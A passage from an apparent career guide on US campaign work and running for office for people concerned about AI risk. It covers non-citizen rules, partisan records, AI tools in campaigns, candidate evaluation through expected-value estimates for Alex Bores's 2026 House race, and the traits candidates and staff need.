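The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on party spending may offer another solution. In Campaigns & Elections' *Nobody Owns The Campaign Talent Problem*, Wilson and Dustin Tropp, the founder of Republican Jobs, point out that parties can now spend without limit on staff for their candidates' campaigns. A party committee could employ organisers for several years, insure them and send them wherever it needs them. Tropp's business recruits such people, so he may benefit if parties hire more of them.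 Parties may also prefer to spend the money on advertising.

### Rules for non-citizens

Most campaign jobs don't require US citizenship, but federal law restricts what foreign nationals can do. The FEC doesn't count permanent residents (green card holders) as foreign nationals, so they can donate and take part in decisions. Other non-citizens generally can't donate. They also can't take part, even indirectly, in decisions about the election activity of a campaign, company, union or political committee. These restrictions also apply to state and local elections.

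Foreign nationals can still volunteer. FEC guidance allows them to attend strategy meetings but not to help manage the committee. The FEC's *AO 2014-20* allowed foreign nationals to write website code and design logos for a PAC without pay.

A British researcher working at an AI safety nonprofit on a temporary visa could build a website for a campaign at weekends, but she couldn't help decide which candidates her employer's PAC will support. She probably couldn't take a paid campaign job either, because most work visas let the holder work only for the employer that sponsored them.

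### Moving into government

Winning candidates need staff quickly. A new House member has about two months between the election and the oath to staff an office, and often hires people from the campaign first. A communications director may become press secretary, and an organiser may move to the district office to help constituents. Governors also hire campaign staff, and a new president has thousands of political jobs to fill.

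There are few figures on how often campaign workers make this move, but the number of openings gives some idea. The House that meets in January 2027 will have at least 70 new members, each of whom can hire up to 18 permanent staff, for a total of more than 1,200 jobs. If each winning campaign had five to ten staff, 350 to 700 people would have a direct connection to a new member. Many of them could get a job if they wanted one, although new members also hire experienced aides from other offices.

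The odds are worse for someone who joins a campaign in a crowded primary, because most of those campaigns will lose. Good work for a losing candidate can still lead to a job, especially if the winner needs more staff for the general election.

In a legislator's office, the aide who covers technology will usually have more influence on an AI bill than the press secretary, and legislators often want that aide to have policy experience. A campaign researcher who hopes to work on AI should write the candidate's technology briefings and ask about legislative jobs before the election.

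### Partisan records and donations

Campaign work publicly ties a person to one party. 80,000 Hours warns that working for a Republican makes it harder to work for a Democrat later, and vice versa, and that some think tanks also consider past employers. Someone who organised for a Democratic Senate candidate in 2026 would probably struggle to get a political appointment in the Trump administration. This could be a serious loss for people working on AI, because the White House can restrict a model without Congress.

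Donations also leave a record. Federal campaigns must report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle, and the public can search these reports. The main online donation platforms, ActBlue and WinRed, report smaller gifts as well. Gifts to advocacy nonprofits usually stay private, but by one estimate they are less than a fifth as effective as direct contributions at helping to elect a particular candidate.

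People can overestimate these drawbacks. Congressional offices mostly hire from their own party, so a partisan record often rules out jobs that a person was unlikely to get or want, and makes others easier to get. Federal law forbids agencies to consider party when filling career civil service jobs, though a rejected applicant might struggle to prove that an agency did so. 80,000 Hours also says that many people in law, policy and nonprofits respect campaign experience.

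This reply is convincing for someone who already knows which party they want to work with, but weaker for a technical expert who needs both parties' trust, such as a model tester who hopes to spend a decade at CAISI. Before volunteering or donating, that person should ask people now in the job how they would view a campaign record.

### Value drift

Value drift means gradually adopting a party's priorities as one's own. A researcher might join a campaign because the candidate supports testing AI models, then take a job at a party committee to gain experience. Three elections later, most of her friends work for the party, and her promotions depend on how many seats it wins. She may decline to help a member of the other party with a good AI bill, and not notice that her aims have changed.

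80,000 Hours considers drifting priorities a real risk in these jobs but gives no figures on how common it is. A change of priorities can also be a sensible response to new information. For example, someone who learns that the majority party decides which AI bills get a hearing has a good reason to care more about which party holds the majority. People's priorities can drift in other jobs too, including at an AI company whose shares they own.

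A staffer can try to tell drift from learning by writing down, before the campaign starts, what the candidate should do about AI within a year of taking office. If the official has done none of it by then, a staffer who still feels satisfied should ask herself why.

### What AI systems already do

Campaigns already use AI for much of their desk work. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a March survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, found that 57 per cent used AI at work every day, up from 34 per cent ten months earlier. Members most often named drafting internal documents and summarising large amounts of text as the most valuable uses. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reported on another 2026 survey, of only 68 campaign professionals, in which 59 per cent used AI to draft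 copy, 53 per cent to create advertising material and 23 per cent to target voters.

Some AI tools do work that campaigns used to give to specialists. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes products that collect information on possible donors and compile dossiers on candidates. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans were polling simulated voters, which is faster and cheaper than polling real ones. The praise for these simulations came from strategists who used them, so it is weak evidence that the simulations predict votes well.

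Campaigns also use AI chatbots to text with voters. Usually a person writes and sends the first message, and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies. One firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July 2026, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). A canvasser who reaches five voters an hour would need about 5,000 hours to have 25,000 conversations. Nathan Rifkin, who helps run a company that provides texting services to progressive groups, objected that a chatbot could give false information or say something horrific in the candidate's name. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with a machine.

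Even a candidate who is wary of AI may decide to use it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". AI-generated advertisements seem to have been less useful. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. But in a Democratic wave he could have won even if the deepfakes had cost him votes.

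### Is campaign work protected from automation?

80,000 Hours calls electoral work relatively protected from automation. It expects laws and institutions to keep humans at least partly in charge of political decisions, so who wins elections will still matter. It also expects candidates to keep relying on human advisers, because campaigns need adaptable people who can work face to face.

The first argument supports the value of winning elections more than the security of campaign jobs, because voters could go on choosing their officials even if campaigns employed half as many people. The second argument has some support from the July survey of 427 professionals, in which only 12 per cent felt threatened by AI and field work had changed least. Wilson said that the people who worried were pollsters and opposition researchers.

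These answers are about the tools available in early and mid-2026. In AAPC's March survey, 38 per cent of consultants had tried AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own, but only 13 per cent were actively using them at work. Wider use of agents by 2028 could remove many tasks that people do today.

The 80,000 Hours claim is therefore most convincing for managers, fundraisers and field directors, who spend much of their time persuading people in person. It is weak for junior analysts, researchers and copywriters, the jobs a technically trained newcomer would naturally apply for. They would probably be safer learning to run a field programme and using AI for the desk work. In a state legislative race, a manager with no other paid staff could use AI to do the research and list-building that only larger campaigns could previously afford.

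## Choosing which candidates to support

A campaign worker's choice of candidate can matter more than how well they do the job, because a good field director can win as many votes for a candidate who will ignore AI in office as for one who will write a law about it.

### What to estimate

The benefit of helping a candidate is

rise in win probability × (value of the candidate in office − value of the likely winner otherwise)

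The first part is how much the help raises the candidate's chance of winning. In a close race, the win-probability formula gives a rough estimate of this from the number of extra votes. If the campaign would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, only the votes that the better person adds should count.

The second part compares the value of electing the candidate with the value of electing their replacement. Help changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have narrowly lost, so the replacement is the rival who would have won without that help. In the primary for a safe seat, that rival is from the same party. Value includes everything a person would do in this office and any later one. A helper can measure it in any unit that also works for the other ways they could spend their time.

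Suppose two candidates lead the primary for an open safe seat, and a volunteer measures value in years of work by a good AI policy researcher. She guesses that electing the first candidate would be worth 200 years more than electing an average member of the party, and electing the second would be worth 40 years more, a difference of 160. If 750 hours of good canvassing add 1 percentage point to the first candidate's chance of winning, they are worth 0.01 × 160, or 1.6 years of research. Since 750 hours is a little over a third of a working year, that would be a good use of the time.

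But she may have misjudged the candidate. A capable member of Congress who wants to be seen acting on AI might broker a weak federal law that blocks stronger state laws for years. Suppose she values that outcome at minus 600.

| What she believes about the first candidate | Expected value | Lead over the rival | Benefit of 1 point, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to be as good as hoped | 200 | 160 | 1.6 |
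| 10% chance of being merely average | 180 | 140 | 1.4 |
| 10% chance of doing harm | 120 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 20% chance of doing harm | 40 | 0 | 0 |

A 10 per cent chance that a candidate will do harm halves the expected benefit of supporting them, and a 20 per cent chance removes it. The chance that the candidate will be average matters much less. Someone who is good at passing laws can also pass harmful ones, so effective candidates need the most checking.

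### Evidence of commitment on AI risk

80,000 Hours warns that it can be hard to find candidates who care enough about an issue to spend political capital (favours and goodwill) on it. The evidence available before an election varies a lot in quality.

| Evidence | What it can help establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bills written | Whether the candidate has turned a concern into legal duties | An advocacy group may have drafted the text, and some sponsors never push for a vote |
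| Political capital spent | What the candidate will give up for the issue | Outsiders see few of the favours, and a fight with an unpopular industry can win votes |
| Staff hired | Whether somebody will work on AI every week | The aide may mostly write speeches, or leave |
| Detailed answers | Whether the candidate understands the choices | A good briefing can produce them |
| Pledges | What supporters can later hold the candidate to | Most are vague, and new bills raise questions nobody foresaw |
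| Scorecards | How a sitting legislator has voted | There are few AI votes, and the scorer chooses which ones count |
| Endorsements | What colleagues and interest groups think | Groups often back friends and likely winners |

Using political capital against real opposition is probably the best evidence, because it is hard to fake. In New York, for example, legislative leaders decide which bills get a vote, and the industry wanted the RAISE Act to fail. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called for a veto. Alex Bores said that Andreessen Horowitz's representatives were calling New York's members of Congress to get them to speak out against the bill. Jack Clark of Anthropic also criticised it, saying that some definitions were too broad or unclear and that it could put smaller companies at risk. Bores's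 persistence despite this criticism is also evidence against the later charge that he was Anthropic's candidate.

Co-sponsoring a bill is much weaker evidence than writing one and getting it passed. The RAISE Act had 34 co-sponsors, and most needed to do little more than add their names.

Pledges work better on issues where the same question keeps coming up. A gun-rights group can ask a candidate to oppose new restrictions and know roughly which votes that covers. A promise to "support AI safety" doesn't settle how to vote on the FRONTIER Act, which would add federal safety duties but pre-empt some state ones. Scorecards have a similar problem. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, so a senator's vote is almost no help in telling whether they care about the subject.

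A candidate's AI plan may be detailed and still not address catastrophic risk. Before Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, State Senator Mallory McMorrow proposed funding apprenticeships with a tax on the use of AI models, according to The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book*. One rival, Haley Stevens, had published no AI plan. The proposal was evidence that McMorrow had thought about AI and jobs, but a supporter worried about catastrophic risk would still have had to ask her about testing and loss of control.

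### Conviction or public opinion

Supporting AI rules has become an easy position for candidates to take. In a March 2026 NBC News poll cited by Rogelberg, 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A candidate's actions before the issue became popular are therefore better evidence of conviction than their current statements.

The bill Bores wrote in 2025 is stronger evidence of his conviction about AI safety than his speeches from 2026. He chose AI safety as his first legislative priority after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, at a time when few voters asked about the issue. Eric Neyman, who set up a working group to rank political donations by their effect on the long-term future, expected Bores to say little about AI during his campaign for Congress. After Leading the Future attacked Bores, AI arguably became his main issue. In his concession speech,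 quoted by Fortune (2026), Bores said, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI".

Willingness to oppose their own party is also a good sign in a candidate. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, defied the White House over AI, though his attacks on money from the technology industry may also have won him votes.

An interviewer can ask a candidate to name a popular AI proposal they would oppose and an unpopular one they would support. A candidate who follows public opinion will struggle to name either. They may still be worth electing, because they will vote for safety rules while the public wants them. But they are unlikely to spend a month fixing an auditing clause that no voter will hear about, and the case for supporting most candidates who focus on AI depends on that kind of work.

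Supporters can also fool themselves. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal from June 2026, called him "the best politician in a generation". The only commenter objected that such an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence. Four years earlier, people in effective altruism gave Carrick Flynn's campaign about $900,000, by one member's estimate. That member thought the donations were reasonable but worried that many donors had followed prominent people without asking how likely the money was to change the result. One of the prominent donors said afterwards that they could have offered a prize for the best argument against giving. Anyone about to recruit friends to a campaign could offer a similar prize of a few hundred dollars.

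### The other criteria

A committed candidate who can't pass laws may achieve little. Sitting legislators have a public record of the bills they have passed. Neyman noted that Bores had passed more bills in his first year than any other first-year legislator in New York. Legislators can raise their count with minor bills, though, so it is better to look at two or three hard ones and ask colleagues who did the work on them. For someone who has never held office, the closest substitute is a record of getting people with different interests to agree.

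Character matters because nobody can foresee which decisions about AI officials will face in 2030. Neyman wants the people who make them to be "smart, sane, and selfless", and considered Bores unusually competent and honest. In December 2025, Neyman estimated that a donation to Bores did about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund, or about 10 times as much for a donor who cared only about preventing an AI takeover. Much of the gap between the two estimates came from how Neyman expected Bores to handle the other decisions that advanced AI would bring. Neyman had met Bores, but politicians are practised at making a good impression, so former staff and opponents are better judges of a candidate's character than a donor after one meeting.

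An official who is excellent on AI will also vote on abortion, taxes and war. Those votes count too, at whatever weight the volunteer gives them. In the earlier example, a volunteer who thinks the first candidate's other votes would do as much harm as losing 100 years of research would cut that candidate's lead from 160 years to 60. A volunteer with the opposite politics would increase the lead. People who agree completely about AI can therefore reasonably work for different candidates.

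Candidates of equal merit may not be equally worth supporting, because the importance of the office and the closeness of the race also matter. When Scott Wiener entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's seat, Neyman rated a launch-day donation to him at about 75 per cent of the value of one to Bores, mainly because Pelosi hadn't yet said whether she would retire. Neyman put the chance that she would at 60 per cent. Without that doubt, Neyman would have rated the two donations almost equally.

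It is worth checking early whether voters like the candidate at all. This was the main lesson Kaufman, a past donor to Flynn, drew in *Coming around to political donations*. Kaufman now treats an earlier win in a local election as valuable evidence, and was glad that Bores already had one.

The first few hundred thousand dollars usually help a campaign more than the last. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* suggests that seed money may win primaries where much larger spending doesn't, and proposes giving modest sums to many candidates with strong local ties. This is a guess based on one line of research and Flynn's well-known defeat. Kaufman adds that charities can't legally give to candidates and that rich donors face the same limits as everyone else. A campaign may therefore be short of direct contributions even when a super PAC is spending millions to support it.

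### Individual merit and party control

In a safe seat, the primary doesn't affect which party controls the chamber, so supporters can compare the candidates as individuals. In a competitive seat, they also have to consider how the result could change the majority. For example, the choice between the Republican Mike Lawler and his Democratic opponent, Cait Conley, in New York's 17th district could affect control of the House. OPB's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) described the seat, which Lawler held, as a toss-up that many Democrats thought they had to win to take the House.

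One calculation can include both the difference between the candidates and their effect on which party holds the majority. Suppose forecasters expect an even split in the House and typically miss by 15 seats. The chance that all the other districts divide equally, leaving one seat to decide the majority, is then about 0.399/15, or 2.7 per cent. A better candidate from the party that would run the House worse is therefore still the better choice, unless control of the House matters more than about 38 times as much as the difference between the two candidates. In the Senate, where forecasts might miss by 4 seats, the chance is about 10 per cent and the threshold falls to about 10 times.

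Whether a majority is worth 38 times as much depends on the candidate and the year. A majority controls committees and the agenda, and it can also change policy without passing anything. 80,000 Hours points to 2016, when Senate Republicans refused to hold hearings for the Supreme Court nominee Merrick Garland and the seat stayed empty until the next administration filled it. When the candidates in a competitive seat have no particular interest in AI, as is true of many, they differ little as individuals, so party control should decide. But a candidate who is exceptional at writing AI bills and is running against an indifferent incumbent could outweigh party control.

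The chance that one seat decides control of the House also falls quickly in a lopsided year. Democrats finished 2026 with at least 39 more seats than they needed, so no single district decided control. A volunteer who had expected such a large win should have given more weight to each candidate's individual merit.

Neyman has combined the two considerations before. When Amish Shah, a Democrat, ran for a toss-up House seat in Arizona, Neyman wanted him to win mainly because of his positions on animal rights, but also because Neyman wanted Democrats to control the House.

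One reason to support candidates in both parties is that overcoming a filibuster or a veto usually takes votes from both, and majorities don't last. A party's first expert on AI risk is also probably more valuable than its tenth, because colleagues ask the first one for advice. If all the money and volunteers go to one party, the other has a reason to treat AI safety as its opponents' cause.

The drawback is that even a good member of Congress votes for their own party's Speaker. Someone who thinks one party would do great harm in power may reasonably help the other party's general-election candidates and look for allies in the party they oppose only in safe seats. Because campaign work ties a person to one party, a group can work with both parties more easily than an individual can. Kaufman judges candidates by what they will probably do in office, not by party, but had given mostly to Democrats.

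### Neyman's case for donating to Bores

The most detailed public calculation of this kind is Neyman's, published on 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his campaign. Neyman gave Bores about a 20 per cent chance of winning and Micah Lasher 50 to 60 per cent, and estimated that $85,000 in donations that day would raise Bores's chance by 1 percentage point.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% |
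| Cost of gaining one vote through advertising | $300 |
| Cost of 1,000 votes | $300,000 |
| Cost of 1 point of win probability, ignoring timing | About $190,000 |
| The same on launch day, when money is worth 2.5 times as much | About $75,000 |
| After a 10% allowance for the industry super PAC's response | About $85,000 |

The 1.6 per cent figure came from a simple simulation. Neyman expected Lasher to get about 35 per cent of the vote, Bores 25 and the city council member Erik Bottcher 15, with a lot of uncertainty around each estimate. Bores lost by less than one percentage point in 1.45 per cent of the simulated elections. With 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes is slightly more than one percentage point, which raises the figure to 1.6 per cent.

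The cost per vote was the weakest input. Neyman started from $100 for a quiet primary, a figure based on intuition and experts' casual estimates, and tripled it because the race would be expensive. The launch-day multiplier reflects the belief that early money attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. Political operatives usually say early money is worth two to four times as much as later money. Neyman used the lower end of that range because operatives have a reason to make donations sound urgent. Neyman thought there was a 50% chance that the true cost of a point was between $40,000 and $170,000.

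The estimate of Bores's value in office was much rougher. Neyman thought the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. Congress accounted for perhaps 10 per cent of the government's influence, and Bores might make Congress 2 per cent better on AI. Neyman then doubled the result, because about half of Bores's effect might come from later jobs outside Congress, such as a cabinet post:

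0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002

So electing Bores would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by 1 in 5,000, and $85,000 would buy a hundredth of that reduction. At that rate, the whole reduction would cost $8.5 million. Training programmes might use that money to start about ten careers in AI governance, and Neyman thought having Bores in Congress was probably worth substantially more.

Neyman's figure of 2 per cent looks optimistic for a new member. Congress has 535 voting members, so an equal share of its influence is about 0.19 per cent, and 2 per cent would give Bores nearly eleven times that. A specialist with a good committee seat could reach that level after several terms, but a first-term member would need unusual luck.

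### The April 2026 revision

Six months later, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30 per cent. Leading the Future had by then spent about $2.5 million attacking Bores, and Neyman thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favourable press coverage.

The effect of a donation had fallen, however. Neyman now expected $3,500 to bring about five votes, or $700 per vote, down from about 12 votes. The same sum would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, compared with 0.04 on launch day. Three changes account for nearly all of the difference. Donations could no longer impress potential endorsers, because the campaign would file no more quarterly reports before the primary. A close result looked about 1.5 times as likely as before, which made each vote more valuable. But so much money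 had entered the race that Neyman divided the value of a donation by about 2.5.

At $700 a vote, donating became less attractive relative to volunteering. Neyman guessed that canvassing or phoning strangers would gain a vote every 5 to 10 hours, and that talking to acquaintances in the district might gain one an hour. The update recommended that people who valued their time at less than $100 an hour volunteer rather than donate.

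Neyman also thought a win would now be worth more. A Bores victory would make Leading the Future's threat to other politicians look empty. The publicity meant that House Democrats would probably treat Bores as a leader on AI from his first term, and it also made him more likely to reach higher office. These arguments are reasonable, but all three depend on how other politicians would react, which is harder to predict than a vote count.

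The update concluded that donating to Bores was still the best available way to help make AI go well, with donating to Wiener second. Lasher's eventual lead of about 3,600 votes doesn't prove this wrong, since Neyman had called Bores an underdog throughout.

### How different was Lasher?

Neyman arrived at the figure of 1 in 5,000 by comparing Congress with and without Bores. Neyman did not subtract whatever share of Bores's value Lasher would provide in the same seat, although Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, after winning, promised to pursue the same AI rules.

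| Share of Bores's value that Lasher provides | Reduction in risk from electing Bores instead |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 |
| A quarter | 1 in 6,700 |
| Half | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three-quarters | 1 in 20,000 |

Lasher will probably vote on AI much as Bores would have. But Neyman gave most weight to work that few members do, such as putting AI safety money into spending bills and rewriting other people's AI bills. NOTUS reported that Lasher campaigned on issues like housing and affordability, and that he said his main aims in Congress were to recharge the Democratic Party and make it a real opposition. A member with those aims might support every good AI bill without starting one. A quarter to a half seems a fair guess, so Lasher's position makes Neyman's estimate somewhat too high but doesn't overturn it.

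The deduction would be much larger for someone who mainly wanted a reliable vote for AI safety, because either candidate would have provided one. It would be smaller for someone who wanted to show other politicians that they could survive an industry attack, because only a Bores victory could have shown that.

Some people in AI safety also worried afterwards that by supporting Bores they had made an enemy of Lasher, a sympathetic member of Congress. Others replied that the lost goodwill mattered very little compared with the chance of electing Bores, since Lasher was unlikely to lead on AI. They are probably right, but advocates could have kept more goodwill by talking to both campaigns before the race became bitter.

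### Votes gained and good done

One reader objected that the Bores volunteer's canvassing estimates left out half the argument. Even if some races are close and modest effort can shift votes, the effort does much good only if the election result matters a great deal and nothing cancels the gain. For example, the effort could cause a backlash, the time could have been better spent elsewhere, or the volunteer could be wrong about which candidate is better.

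The objection is correct that estimates of votes are only part of the calculation, because a campaign can be very good at winning votes for the wrong person. The other part is how much difference the candidate makes in office, and some legislators' records suggest this is sometimes large. For example, California would probably have had a later or weaker AI safety law without Wiener. This evidence supports helping candidates with similar records, but it gives little support to helping everyone who calls for AI safety.

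Even for a strong candidate, the second part is far less certain than the first. Neyman got his figure of 1 in 5,000 by multiplying four guesses. If each guess could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be off by a factor of nine.

Supporting a candidate could also have the opposite of the intended effect. One critic of the case for Bores pointed out that he had described safety as good for innovation and had praised public funding for an AI research lab in New York. The critic argued that if governments could one day halt the development of the most advanced models, Bores might oppose it more firmly than an average Democrat with no strong views. The critic still thought Bores might be the better choice if moderate rules were the realistic goal. Whether to elect a candidate can therefore depend on which AI policies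 a person thinks would help, even when the facts about the candidate are not in dispute.

This is a good reason to spend more time checking the candidate. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of harm left the canvassing worth 0.8 years of research. Suppose that with a week of interviews and reading, the volunteer could identify half of the harmful candidates in time to walk away, without rejecting any good ones. The expected benefit would then rise to about 1.1 years. An extra week of canvassing would add only about 0.04 years.

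### Questions to ask before joining a campaign

80,000 Hours advises people to ask their networks about a candidate before committing to a campaign. The most useful questions are:

1. Who will probably win if this candidate loses, and what would that person do about AI?
2. What has the candidate done about AI risk that cost them something, and did they do it before it was popular?
3. What do the candidate's best-informed critics say, and could this person do serious harm in office?
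4. Has the candidate ever got a difficult bill or agreement through, and would this office let them do it again?
5. Have voters elected the candidate before, and is the race likely to be close?
6. If the seat is competitive, would a win help the party you want in control of the chamber?
7. What would the campaign do without you, and what else could you do with the time?
8. Would you still be comfortable with a public record of having helped this candidate if they lost or disappointed you?

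## Which path suits whom

Few people ever run for office, even among those with the usual qualifications. In 2021, Fox and Lawless surveyed about 5,000 American graduates with full-time jobs for *The Invincible Gender Gap in Political Ambition*. They found that 47 per cent of the men and 32 per cent of the women had considered running, but only 8 and 4 per cent had run. Among voters in general, Change Research (2026) found in July that 28 per cent had thought about it. Campaign work is much easier to enter and leave, so someone who wants to affect elections has to decide whether they are suited to the harder path of running.

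### What candidates need

80,000 Hours thinks candidates need to be patient, be comfortable with public scrutiny, like talking to people all day, and tolerate a high risk of losing after a large investment. They also have to ask for money constantly. Most of this is practitioners' opinion, but researchers have studied which parts of the job put people off.

Lawless and Fox (2012), in *Men Rule*, asked roughly 3,600 lawyers, business leaders, educators and political activists which parts of a campaign they disliked so much that they would not run.

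| Deterrent | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 38% | 29% |
| Less time with family | 30% | 21% |
| Possibly having to run a negative campaign | 28% | 16% |
| Asking for contributions | 19% | 16% |
| Going door to door | 10% | 7% |

Fundraising put off fewer people than its reputation would suggest. But about seven in ten of these people had raised money before, unlike many engineers and researchers, and few had done it for hours every day. In *Want to reduce polarization in Congress?*, a 2019 summary for the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes fundraising as the main burden of running.

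These surveys show why people stay out of politics, not what makes a candidate win. *Personality and political careers* (2020) compared 1,193 candidates in Canadian local elections with ordinary citizens. The candidates were more extraverted, more emotionally stable and more open to new experiences. But the more open candidates were slightly more likely to lose, and the study concluded that the traits that lead people to run differ from those that help them win. So an introvert who can stand the work shouldn't assume that voters will reject them.

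People are also poor judges of their own suitability. In the 2021 survey, 60 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women said they handled criticism well, and men were almost twice as likely to call themselves "very qualified" for office, although their credentials were similar. Fox and Lawless suspect that women underrate themselves and men do the opposite. Women who run for Congress win as often as men and raise as much money, so a woman's feeling that she is unqualified is weak evidence that she would lose.

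Encouragement to run seems to matter a great deal. For a typical white woman in the survey, the estimated chance of having considered a run was 23 per cent if nobody in politics had suggested it and 56 per cent if somebody had. Part of the difference is probably because party officials approach people who already seem interested. People who haven't been approached can still ask a local party chair about running.

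Practitioners give more specific advice, with less evidence behind it. In Leadership Institute's *Door to Door* (2025), a former candidate recalls that a successful politician, on hearing of the plan to run, asked whether the door-knocking had started. The guide calls door-knocking the most important task in that race. Daily Kos' *NutsBolts* (2016), written for Democrats, advises people not to run if their partner is opposed, which fits the survey answers about family time. Consultants publish lists of what winners have in common. Carolina Journal's *5 attributes of a winning candidate*, for example, starts with a record of service to others. Such lists are weak evidence unless someone checks how many losing candidates had the same qualities.

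Ben Samuels, who ran for Congress in Missouri, says he enjoyed talking to people who rarely think about politics, including those who would never vote for him. He held one event at a bar where he was sure no candidate had ever been. Someone who would dread that event may still be able to campaign, but would have to do something similar several times a week for a year.

### What campaign staff need

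Campaign staff need to pick up unfamiliar tasks quickly, finish them without much supervision and tolerate unstable work. 80,000 Hours also values retail and customer service experience, because it involves dealing with the public. These are practitioners' judgements too. The best-researched trait is reading data soberly, because researchers have measured how often campaigns fail at it.

In 2012 the political scientists Ryan Enos and Eitan Hersh asked almost 4,000 Democratic campaign workers, including staffers, interns and volunteers, to predict the results of their own races. Good Authority's *Campaigns are not good at estimating whether they will win* reports the answers from 127 races below the presidency. Among campaigns without an incumbent, 93 per cent predicted a better result than they got, and most of these campaigns predicted a win and lost. No campaign predicted a loss and then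 won. The survey was anonymous, so the workers didn't need to sound confident for the press. Republicans made the same mistake that year. Mitt Romney's internal polls suggested he would lose the presidential election, but the mood at his rallies gave some of his staff hope.

Some optimism is useful, since volunteers work harder for a candidate they expect to win. But a manager who wrongly thinks the campaign is ahead will see no reason to change its message or to tell the candidate to withdraw. A staff member who can say early that a campaign is losing, and show why, is useful if the manager will listen.

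People on both paths often lose. A candidate may lose once, in public, after giving up a year's salary. A campaign staff member risks less in each race but may lose five in ten years, often for reasons unrelated to their work.

### The pundit's fallacy

80,000 Hours thinks the most important skill in campaign work is thinking strategically about winning. When asked what a campaign should say, people who care about politics tend to answer with whatever they find convincing themselves. In 2010 the journalist Matthew Yglesias named this error the pundit's fallacy, the belief that a politician can become more popular by doing "what the pundit wants substantively" (quoted in The Non Sequitur's *The Pundit's Fallacy*). His examples were left-wing populists who thought Barack Obama should act more like a left-wing broadcaster, and centrists who thought he should act more like a centrist columnist.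 Powell points out in *The Centrist Fallacy* that the temptation isn't limited to pundits.

In 2026, many voters were angrier about data centres and electricity bills than about losing control of AI. A good strategist would know this and might advise a candidate to talk about bills before the election, then work on AI testing rules after taking office in January. Someone who worries about losing control of AI might instead want the candidate to open every speech with that risk.

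There is good evidence that people in politics make this mistake. The political scientists Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira asked lobbyists, officials, journalists and others how much public support ten policies had. In *Elites misperceive the public* (Grossmann 2024), Furnas says they overestimated support for policies they strongly favoured by about 12 percentage points, and underestimated support for policies they strongly opposed by about as much. Canvassers may be no better at judging voters. *Party Activists as Campaign Advertisers* (Enos and Hersh 2015) studied workers on Obama's 2012 campaign. According to the abstract on Election Law Blog, those talking to swing voters held unusually extreme views and cared about issues that were not typical of the electorate.

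80,000 Hours suggests that people who are not very ideological, and are a little wary of politics, may be better suited to this work because they are less prone to wishful thinking. The research supports this only in part. Furnas found the same error among weak partisans as among strong ones, but it was smaller among people with only a weak opinion on the policy in question. Someone with little party loyalty but intense views on AI may therefore misjudge public opinion on AI, the subject they most want to advise on, even if they judge it well on taxes.

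Detachment from party feeling also makes it easier to admit that the other side's candidate is better on AI, or to leave a campaign that has stopped being useful. It may help a candidate win, too. Hall compared House districts where a moderate narrowly won the primary with districts where a more extreme candidate did, and found that the extreme nominees did much worse in the general election. But that result is about candidates' positions, and people with strong party feeling can hold moderate ones.

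Campaigns also need committed people. Volunteers with strong views may work longer hours, but moderate volunteers are more likely to stick to the campaign's message (Chewning, Green and colleagues, 2024, *Campaign Principal-Agent Problems*). Bruenig (2026), in *Yglesias, Israel, and Moderation*, objects more broadly to following the polls. Yglesias now advises Democrats to criticise Israel because public opinion has moved that way. Bruenig argues that it would never have moved if every Democrat had followed the polls in 2023, because politicians help to change public opinion by taking positions before they are popular.

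Bruenig is right about movements that have several years to work, and AI safety is a good example. Scott Wiener and Alex Bores wrote their bills when few voters were asking for them. But a campaign manager with eight weeks left can't wait for public opinion to change. People who couldn't bear to leave their main concern out of a leaflet would probably do better in advocacy.

*The Pundit's Fallacy and the Jews*, published by eJewishPhilanthropy, offers a test for judging pundits. A pundit is probably worth listening to if they sometimes admit that a policy they favour would be bad strategy, but not if their preferences always turn out to be the winning strategy. Anyone considering campaign work can apply a similar test by writing down three things they believe about AI that a candidate should not say in public. If they can't think of any, they probably aren't ready to choose a campaign's message.

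### The paths side by side

| | Running for office | Campaign work |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first effect | About 20 months from announcement to oath for a House seat, then longer to influence a law | Weeks to start; any effect on AI begins when the candidate takes office |
| Money at risk | Often a year's income, sometimes over $100,000 for a well-paid person | Lower pay and months without work between campaigns |
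| Reputation at risk | Opponents search the candidate's whole past and attack family, employer and friends | A lasting link to one party, but little public attention |
| Number of attempts | Usually a few before donors and party figures lose interest | One or two races every election cycle for as long as the person can stand it |
| Control over policy | A vote, bills, hearings and a staff | Almost none after the election, unless the winner hires them |
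| Options after losing | The old job, a second run with a better donor list, or work for another candidate | The next campaign, a legislator's office, a party committee or a consultancy |

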